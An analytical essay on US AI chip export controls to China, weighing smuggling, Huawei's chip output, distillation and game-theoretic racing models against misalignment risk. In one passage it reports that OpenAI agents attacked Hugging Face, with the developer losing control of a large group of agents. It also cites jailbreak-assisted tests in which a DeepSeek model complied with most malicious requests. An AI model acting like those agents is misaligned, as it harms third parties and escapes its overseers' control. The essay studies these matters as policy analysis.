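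Chinese companies also built up stockpiles. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, hoarded foreign memory. McGuire reports that TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, sometimes by years, but they run out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its foreign stock in 2026.

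The November rule's effect depends on enforcement. The Commerce Department had eight export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, only one in Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and has asked for money for 65 by the end of 2027. Closing one route can also push chips into another. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers may now smuggle their chips into China.

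Even with the leaks, China has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI calculates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because American companies have far more money to spend. But China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. The controls have probably kept them from buying a large part of the compute they would otherwise have bought.

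### Chinese chips and the equipment controls

Chip controls can take effect within months, but equipment controls take years because they limit only the chips that China has yet to make. The main limit is lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. Without the most advanced machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei can compensate by using more silicon per chip, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so more are wasted. Memory is the other bottleneck. China's production of high-bandwidth memory was so small at the start of 2026 that Huawei designed one version of its newest chip around slower memory.

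Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire reached the same figures by comparing the two companies' published product plans and multiplying each chip's performance by assumed production. McGuire's assumptions were deliberately generous to Huawei, which would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many chips, Huawei would make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

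The generous assumptions may not be all that generous. McGuire assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 for this case, double the highest public estimates, and Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made exactly that many. For 2026 Epoch AI worked upwards from the memory supply:

| Memory used | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
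| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4% by this method too. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. In practice its share is probably lower still, because its software gets less out of each chip.

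The 4% figure compares Huawei's production with one American company's in a single year, so it doesn't measure China's total compute relative to America's. It leaves out the compute that China has imported, smuggled or rented, which is why China's share of the world's compute is much larger than Huawei's share of production.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that restricting sales to China only pushes it to build its own industry. His argument has some merit. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told The Straits Times that Nvidia's share was 55% in 2025. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have had little reason to accept worse chips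 and immature software. When BIS released its November rule, SMIC's shares rose as much as 9%. Huawei has since said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German market report.

Anthropic replies that China's drive to make its own chips predates the controls. Beijing launched a national chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy years before the 2022 rules, and Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite the money. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Nvidia does in the opposite one. Anthropic is right about the dates, but they show only that Beijing would have funded a chip industry without the controls, not that Chinese companies would have bought its chips.

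So far, extra demand for Chinese chips has mostly led to queues rather than more chips. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. A manufacturer in that position needs machines and memory more than it needs customers, and the equipment controls restrict both. The objection is therefore strongest against chip controls alone, which would create demand for Chinese chips without limiting the supply.

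Beijing's treatment of the H200 also counts against the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent. The H200 is much better than anything Huawei makes, yet Beijing told companies to buy Chinese chips and held up the shipments. McGuire saw Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That was plausible at the time, and the US did later approve the H200, but bargaining is a weaker explanation for turning down the H200 itself.

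Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) makes it possible to put rough numbers on the dispute. Rhodium, a research firm, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rentals. In one scenario Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other it enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. These are the resulting ratios for 2030:

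| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud providers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China's chip production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States with a much larger advantage than rentals do. If Huang is completely right, production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly without them, and the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under both policies. Strict controls would still have helped earlier, since the ratio in 2027 is 12 to 1 with them and 7 to 1 with rentals. On these figures, the self-sufficiency effect could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030. It would have to be even stronger to leave the United States worse off in that year, though it might do so later.

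Which controls matter most therefore depends on when AGI is expected. Someone who expects it by 2028 should care mostly about the 2027 ratio, and so about chip controls. If it is expected in the mid-2030s, controls on chipmaking equipment matter more, and a Chinese industry that chip controls helped to build is a greater worry. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, even if it meets its targets, but Huawei's first chip with vertically stacked computing layers, a way around the lithography limit, is due in 2030.

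The main historical comparison is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies ran from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom relied on each member to police its own companies, and some companies broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union still stayed years behind in computing, even though it copied IBM's designs.

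CoCom's experience is more worrying for equipment controls than for chip controls. A few milling machines were enough to matter, and a few dozen smuggled lithography machines could supply a factory for years. A few smuggled AI chips are nearly useless for frontier training, which takes tens of thousands, so chip controls can still cause a shortage even if some chips get through. Equipment controls do have one advantage, because advanced machines need regular servicing and spare parts from their makers. Allied governments can cut these off after a sale, though Anthropic lists servicing among the loopholes still open.

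### From less compute to weaker models

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models trail American models by about six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Most other estimates are also around six months. That gap is small given how much less compute China has. 80,000 Hours puts the American compute advantage at roughly 16 to 1, while Rhodium puts it at 6 to 1, which shows how much these ratios depend on what the analyst counts.

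A simple model helps to show what such a ratio should be worth. Assume that both countries know the same training methods and that a model's ability depends on the compute behind it, adjusted for how efficiently those methods use it. China then reaches a given level once this adjusted compute has grown enough to make up for its disadvantage:

Lag in years = log R / log g

Here R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and g is the factor by which compute, adjusted for efficiency, grows each year. McGuire estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. The faster efficiency improves, the shorter the lag that a given compute ratio produces. At a ratio of 16 to 1, the lag is 23 months if efficiency does not improve. If efficiency triples every year, g rises to 12.6 and the lag falls to 13 months.

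The Institute for Progress also estimated 13 months, using an index of model capabilities. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary that reports the institute's work second-hand, the institute attributes the shortfall to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation is thought to close about half of the gap. It may not explain the whole shortfall, since Chinese developers could also be getting more out of each chip or have more chips than outsiders have counted.

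Distillation seriously weakens the case for controls because it doesn't require any chips to cross a border. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Only the companies whose models are being distilled can block it directly, and one company's defences may just lead distillers to use another's models. A source told Reuters that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times).

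A shortage of compute can also encourage efficiency. *Weekly Review 34/2026*, from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that export restrictions and tight financing led Chinese developers to concentrate on models that need less computation. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Z.AI says it performs as well as models three or four times that size. Anthropic responds that finding better methods takes many experiments, and therefore compute. When Chinese developers publish a method that halves the cost of training, American companies can also use it, and on a much larger stock of chips, so the method helps China in absolute terms without closing much of the gap.

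The November rule is the best test so far of whether losing compute delays models. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that it rents most of its training compute overseas, and that losing all of it could lengthen the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but also blamed better defences against distillation, so the delay would not isolate the effect of lost compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocked distillation mostly affects interim updates, while lost compute affects the large training runs behind flagships. If he is right, most of the rule's effect has yet to appear.

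Doubling the interval between a company's releases from six months to twelve adds only three months to the average US lead, if each new model is as good relative to the American frontier as before. This is because the average age of the company's newest model rises from three months to six. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute ratio in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. In the simple model, that doubling adds about three months to the lead if efficiency triples every year and about six if it does not improve. ChinaTalk's headline figure for the rental rule, six months, is at the top of that range and depends on the Commerce Department enforcing the rule.

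Anthropic goes much further, suggesting that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the remaining loopholes and stopped distillation. The lower end is plausible because, with efficiency tripling every year, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of about 13 to 1, close to Rhodium's figure for strict enforcement in 2027. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 160 to 1, nearly ten times the highest ratio in Rhodium's scenarios. The United States could reach 24 months with a smaller compute advantage only if American companies also kept their best training methods to themselves, which export controls on chips do nothing to ensure.

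## Does a longer US lead reduce misalignment risk?

A longer lead over China could reduce misalignment risk in two ways. It could give American developers time to slow down and work on safety, or it could make it more likely that the first very powerful AI comes from the country with the more careful developers. At present, competition among American companies mostly prevents the first, because a company that slows down could still fall behind its domestic rivals. There is little evidence for the second, and most of it concerns misuse rather than misalignment.

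### Why being ahead might make a developer more careful

Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level with or close behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will delay safety rules for fear of losing ground. A developer with a comfortable lead would have slack, meaning time it can give up without being overtaken.

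*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

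A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ = 0.2 and enmity at 0.8. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can then win by dropping its own safety just below 0.3, which is worth almost 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the follower cuts corners and the leader has to do the same to stay in front. This stops when the follower no longer gains by undercutting:

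s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2, the leader ends up with a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers that chance to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 eliminates it. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A policy that increased both the lead and the enmity by a quarter would not change the risk.

More teams usually increase the risk. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More information can also increase the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything.

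*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about letting firms see whether a rival has stopped. In its model, two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Once the danger is high enough, each would stop if the other did, and seeing a rival stop usually helps both to do so. If firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. Proof that a competitor has paused could therefore make a close race safer, even though publishing capability scores could make it more dangerous.

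Armstrong and colleagues' model clearly supports the idea that leads help, but it assumes that a team with enough slack can make its AI completely safe, and that the follower's corner-cutting is harmless unless the follower wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops the second assumption. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period either can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. An attempt by either state to deploy the technology can cause a disaster that harms both.

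A simplified calculation shows why the follower matters. Suppose the follower is certain to lose the race if it waits, while an immediate attempt has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of winning. If the follower values a disaster at −1 and losing at −e, where e is its enmity, the attempt is better than waiting when 0.4e is greater than 0.1, which means e is above 0.25. If the attempt has only a 2% chance of winning, e has to exceed 0.83. A follower that is far behind therefore tends to give up, but one that is within reach of the leader may gamble.

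The full model has the same pattern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower holds back if hostility between the two sides is only moderate or if it is not very capable, so a gap is safer than a tie. If hostility is high and the follower is capable, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. The leader may then also take more risks, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. China is about six months behind and is a capable follower, so a slightly longer gap could leave it still capable but more desperate. A much longer gap might lead it to give up. The model can't be used to estimate how many months that would take, because it represents progress as three levels of knowledge.

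There is also some experimental evidence on whether being ahead makes people careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had paired participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The unsafe option also paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who were ahead tended to choose it less.

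This finding is fragile. It came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had just chosen the safe option. Among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimates link a lead to slightly more risk-taking. The opponent's previous choice predicted behavior much more reliably than a lead did. If AI companies behave similarly, a lead may help a careful company stay careful but not make a reckless company more careful.

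### How much of the lead a company can use

Armstrong and colleagues' formula uses the leading team's lead over the second-ranked team, wherever that team is. For the leading American developer, the closest competitor is usually another American company. Michael Dickens (2026) supports export restrictions, but he concedes in a footnote to *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that American AI companies mostly face pressure from each other and that the restrictions do nothing about this.

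Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer and one month ahead of an American rival. If the company stops improving its models for a year, the rival catches up after one month and then takes the lead, so the world gets a dangerous model only one month later than it would have. Export controls that added three months to the company's lead over China would not lengthen the delay it can achieve on its own.

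| Who slows down | Usable months with a 12-month lead over China | Usable months if controls add three |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | 1 | 1 |
| Every US company | 12 | 15 |
| Every US company, but Washington insists on staying nine months ahead | 3 | 6 |

If US companies slow down instead of stopping, they spread the extra time from their lead over a longer period but don't gain more of it. At half speed, they would take 24 months to use up a 12-month lead, and they would finish the same work 12 months later than at full speed.

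The usable time may be somewhat longer than the lead, because followers learn from leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan calculated the 81% from the six- and 12-month figures, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. An American rival could also copy the leader, probably more easily.

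The other 11 months in the example become available only if all the American companies slow down together. Congress could limit how fast they develop frontier models, the companies could make an enforceable agreement among themselves, or the government could take charge of development, as in Plan B.

One company's restraint might also spread. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which competitors slow down in response to a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously. But in a second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals slow only part of the way. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months,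 with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if all three followed a rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. One company following the rule alone would achieve much less.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model the race continues as before. Companies could also reach the slower pace if they all published their findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. But Chinese developers would get the findings too, which would end the US lead as well as the domestic race.

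Once a common rule exists, the lead over China limits how much American companies can slow down. Gan calculates that in the two-country version of the model, American companies that slowed as much as would be in their joint interest would fall behind the foreign follower after about 14 months. Controls that lengthened the lead would then allow more time for safety work, so they are much more useful to a government that is prepared to restrain its own companies than to one that is not.

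### Whether anyone would spend it

The heads of at least two leading AI companies say that competition stops them from pausing. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei also thinks that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. If he is right, a longer US lead would let them slow down more.

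A longer US lead would not remove commercial pressure. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with commitments this large has strong reasons to keep releasing better models even if no Chinese developer is close behind.

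The US government could force companies to slow down, and a secure lead would weaken the main argument against doing so. But President Trump treats the lead as something to extend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper also argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States already has more room to slow down than its politicians believe. The obstacle would then be their belief in a close race. Extending the lead by a few months might not change that belief, because politicians who see any lead as precarious will always want a longer one before they agree to slow down.

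Export controls have one advantage over other ways of getting ahead, which is that they lengthen the US lead by slowing the follower and don't require American developers to cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that racing involves a willingness to sacrifice some safety for speed. A country that builds its lead by going faster may therefore give up the safety that the lead was supposed to make possible.

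### What the extra time would buy

Suppose the United States does restrain its companies and gains a year. How much this lowers the risk depends on how hard alignment is.

In the favourable case, one more year of work on nearly finished systems would solve the problem. A lead helps most in this case, but most of the benefit comes from reaching 12 usable months. With only six, developers would have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting China pass them. With 12 they could finish the work, and going from 12 to 18 would add only a margin for error. Export controls would matter a great deal if they happened to extend the lead from less than 12 usable months to at least 12.

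The follower would still build its own AI later, possibly without having done the same safety work. In Gan's two-country model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leader reduces this to 29%. But this assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, for instance because its AI can protect everyone else. If each country's programme remains dangerous until it is complete, the pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%, or to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. If the US government solved alignment first, it would therefore have good reason to share the solution with China. Sharing is easier for methods that reveal little about how to build stronger models.

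Gan also varies the follower's speed, which gives a rough idea of what controls add. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, extends the leader's longest possible pause from 12 months to 13.4. The risk falls from 29% to 28% if the leader still pauses for only 12 months, and to 24% if it pauses for the full 13.4. Halving the rate at which ideas leak to the follower has a larger effect, lowering the risk to 18% if the leader uses all the extra time. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show that most of the benefit of slowing a follower can depend on the leader slowing down too.

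The timing of the slowdown also matters. A rule that capped the monthly risk from American AI systems would slow development mainly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and would let the follower catch up then. In the model, this raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period and reserves a quarter of compute for safety research lowers it to 41%.

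In the unfavourable case, alignment is still unsolved after ten years of work. A lead of one or two years is then far too short, even if developers use it well. When it ends, they face the same choice as before, but China has caught up. The delay still has some value, since people would have another year or two, and governments might use the time to reach an agreement. But if researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, waiting can add risk, because the models already in use remain dangerous for longer. Only a halt that included China would be long enough. Someone who expects this case should judge export controls almost entirely by how they affect the chances of such a halt.

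Partial progress, which falls between these cases, can increase the danger. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. A safety advance that lowered the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall danger, because both states would start deploying the technology. A year of alignment research could have a similar effect if it produced methods that reassured developers but didn't work reliably on stronger systems.

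### Are American developers more careful?

If a Chinese-built system would be more likely to be misaligned than an American one, a longer US lead could reduce risk even if nobody slowed down. The benefit is the increase in the chance that an American developer builds the system first, multiplied by the difference in risk between the two systems. If export controls raised that chance from 85% to 95%, and a Chinese system would be ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk would fall by one percentage point. Since American companies are already ahead, controls can't raise their chance of being first very much, so the difference in risk would have to be large for the benefit to be large.

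Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. Anthropic adds that an outside assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, found the same pattern for requests about weapons of mass destruction.

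Anthropic chose which figures to present, and the DeepSeek model dates from May 2025. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, and it probably reflects a real difference in how much the developers had worked on safeguards.

Refusal tests are much weaker evidence about misalignment than about misuse, because they measure whether a model will help a person who wants to do harm. A model could refuse every malicious request and still deceive its developers or resist being switched off. Helping criminals isn't necessarily a sign of misalignment either, since the model may be doing exactly what its users ask. Refusal and alignment are connected to some extent, because a developer that can't make its model refuse reliably may also struggle to give it other aims reliably. But refusal tests don't measure hidden aims, and companies' commercial reasons for preventing embarrassing misuse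 don't extend to every form of misalignment.

The publication figure is a little more relevant, since outsiders can't check a developer that discloses nothing. But it measures disclosure, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. Anthropic also acknowledges that growing numbers of researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles are concerned about safety, although it says this has not brought their practices up to American standards. Another difference is that Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, so they can't recall the copies if they later discover a dangerous flaw. This would matter for misalignment, but Anthropic notes that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private.

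The American record on misalignment itself is not reassuring, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. The public knows this because OpenAI disclosed it, and a Chinese developer could have had a similar incident and kept quiet. The incident therefore can't show that American developers are worse, but it does show that a developer can be more open and have better refusals and still lose control of a large group of agents.

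A useful comparison would give both countries' models the same tests for deception, sabotage and cheating, and would examine how developers monitor the agents they use internally. It would also have to account for a future in which a Chinese developer has reached the frontier, perhaps under close government supervision, and American developers face whatever competitive pressure exists then. The present evidence gives a modest reason to prefer that an American company leads, but it does not support a confident claim that the company's models would be aligned.

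### The argument about authoritarian power

Anthropic argues for a lead mainly because of who would control powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse, but AI could do the work instead. Anthropic points to the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and to its army's purchases of commercial AI for drone swarms and cyberattacks. It also gives the example of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese company had developed such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it.

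This argument assumes that AI does what its owners want, so it is strongest if misalignment is solved or turns out to be mild. It can justify export controls even if every misalignment-based argument for them fails. Suppose controls raise the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by one percentage point but lower the chance of lasting authoritarian dominance by five. Someone weighing only these two risks would support controls if they considered such dominance more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe.

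The argument has weak points. Rendall and colleagues observe that at most one country can win a race, and that it may not be the United States. A US government with unchallenged AI could also abuse its power, at home or abroad. But many people think the authoritarian danger is reason enough to keep the best chips out of China, whether or not a longer US lead would help alignment research.

The two arguments are hard to combine because preventing Chinese dominance requires the United States to keep its lead, while gaining time for alignment requires using it up. If the United States uses six months of a 12-month lead for safety work, only six months of lead remain. The goal in Anthropic's paper is to create and maintain a lead, which the paper says would also help the United States influence AI safety in China. The misalignment case for controls therefore depends partly on how many months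 of the lead the government would be willing to give up.

A similar tension divides two writers who both worry about superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that the US government was determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning it. He wrote that if it was going to put winning first, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, found this bizarre coming from someone who thinks the race is a disaster. He said that people who reason abstractly often see a bad outcome as inevitable and then get annoyed with anyone who fails to move towards it. He asked why anyone should help a government do better in a dangerous race when international cooperation is what matters.

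One of Mowshowitz's defenders replied that Ngo had misread the argument. Mowshowitz was addressing people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China but oppose the chip restrictions that would slow China down, and arguing that their own goal requires the restrictions. He doesn't share that goal. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon, which he sees as another reason for the restrictions.

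The reply clears Mowshowitz of inconsistency, since people can argue from premises they reject. It doesn't fully answer Ngo, who also objected to the effects of making the argument. An official who accepts the argument may tighten chip controls, but may also conclude that American companies should go faster and that safety rules are a handicap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. Anyone who defends export controls by telling governments that they are in such a race may get the controls but also make both sides less willing to slow down.

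## How export controls could increase misalignment risk

Export controls could raise misalignment risk mainly by making an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach or verify. They could also provoke retaliation and make war more likely. The evidence is strongest for the harm to verification, because smuggling is already happening. Talks on AI have survived the controls so far, but nobody has yet tested whether a binding deal would survive them.

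### Lost trust and a stronger race

If the United States denies China chips and then proposes that both countries slow down, the Chinese government may see the slowdown as another way to keep China behind. It may also conclude that the United States considers AI decisive for military power, and put more money and people into its own AI programme. Geoffrey Miller made this second point in a comment on *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a 2022 forum post by poppinfresh. Miller had taught online classes for a Chinese university, and his impression was that learning about AI was something of a patriotic duty there. That impression doesn't show that the controls changed what China spends.

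The best evidence that export controls can damage safety talks comes from the US-China meeting on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites former Biden administration officials who say the Chinese side tied progress on safety to lifting the chip controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues more broadly that US policy has blocked an international safety regime, since no rules can work globally without China's government and companies. He is right about China's role, but he also describes China presenting its own AI safety institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, so the controls had not stopped Chinese safety work.

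Beijing also judges American offers of cooperation by the controls that come with them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that the United States should keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by condemning fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, had earlier complained that Anthropic's policy paper recommended slowing China down when it could have advocated dialogue. These reactions are only moderate evidence, because governments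 often denounce in public what they are willing to discuss in private. Still, they suggest that it will be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a proposal that combines controls with cooperation.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the distrust and the race both predate them. In 2017, five years before the first restrictions, China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The demand made at Geneva also did not last. US officials say that China did not mention export controls when the two sides discussed AI in September 2026.

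### A smaller bargaining range

Export controls could make a deal less likely even if the two governments trusted each other completely. Each government's outside option, or what it gets without an agreement, is a race, and neither will accept a deal that is worth less to it than racing. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both prefer to racing.

Suppose an agreement to slow down is worth 100 in total, which the two countries divide by negotiating over such things as compute limits, access to chips and trade. Racing is worth 40 to the United States and 30 to China. The size of the range is then:

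Range = value of the deal − US outside option − Chinese outside option = 100 − 40 − 30 = 30

The US share can be anything from 40 to 70, so an equal split satisfies both countries.

Now suppose export controls lengthen the US lead, so that racing is worth 55 to the United States and 25 to China. The range of splits both countries would accept narrows to 20 points, with the US share between 55 and 75. An equal split would leave the United States five points worse off than racing, so it would refuse. Both countries would still gain from a 60–40 split, but China would have to accept less than half.

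The bargaining range shrinks whenever controls add more to the US outside option than they take from China's. In the example, it shrinks because the combined value of racing rises from 70 to 80. If every American gain were an equal Chinese loss, the range would shift in America's favour but stay the same size. The combined value could rise for a good reason. If a longer lead leaves more time for safety work, a race is less likely to end in a disaster that harms both countries, so avoiding it is less urgent.

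A smaller range makes a deal less likely, partly because inspections and the risk of cheating reduce a deal's value. If they reduce its value to the two countries by 25 points in total, a range of 30 leaves five points to share, while a range of 20 leaves nothing. Governments also have to guess at each other's outside options. Each may hold out for more than its minimum, and a narrower range makes their demands more likely to be incompatible.

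Whether this makes controls harmful overall depends on how likely a deal would be without them. Without controls, the expected combined value is 70 + 30p, where p is the chance of a deal. With controls, it is 80 + 20q, where q is the new chance. If p is 50%, controls do net harm only if they cut the chance of a deal below 25%. If p is less than a third, controls come out ahead even if they eliminate any chance of a deal, so on these numbers the bargaining objection counts against controls only if a deal was more likely than that.

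But this calculation holds only if the controls make the race safer. US officials might value racing at 55 because they overestimate how much their lead will help them. If the true combined value of racing is still 70, any reduction in the chance of a deal is a loss with no offsetting benefit. This is a serious possibility, because competition among American companies currently stops any one of them from using most of the lead over China for safety.

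### Why the effect could go either way

From a different starting point, export controls can make a deal possible. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, while racing is worth 40 to the United States and 65 to China, which expects to catch up soon. Racing is worth 105 to the two countries combined, so no division of the deal can satisfy both. If controls lower the value of racing to 45 for China and raise it to 45 for the United States, the total falls to 90, which leaves a bargaining range of 10. An equal split of the deal then gives each country five points more than racing.

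| | Racing is worth to the US | Racing is worth to China | Bargaining range | Who rejects an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China willing, no controls | 40 | 30 | 30 | Nobody |
| China willing, controls | 55 | 25 | 20 | The United States |
| China reluctant, no controls | 40 | 65 | None | China |
| China reluctant, controls | 45 | 45 | 10 | Nobody |

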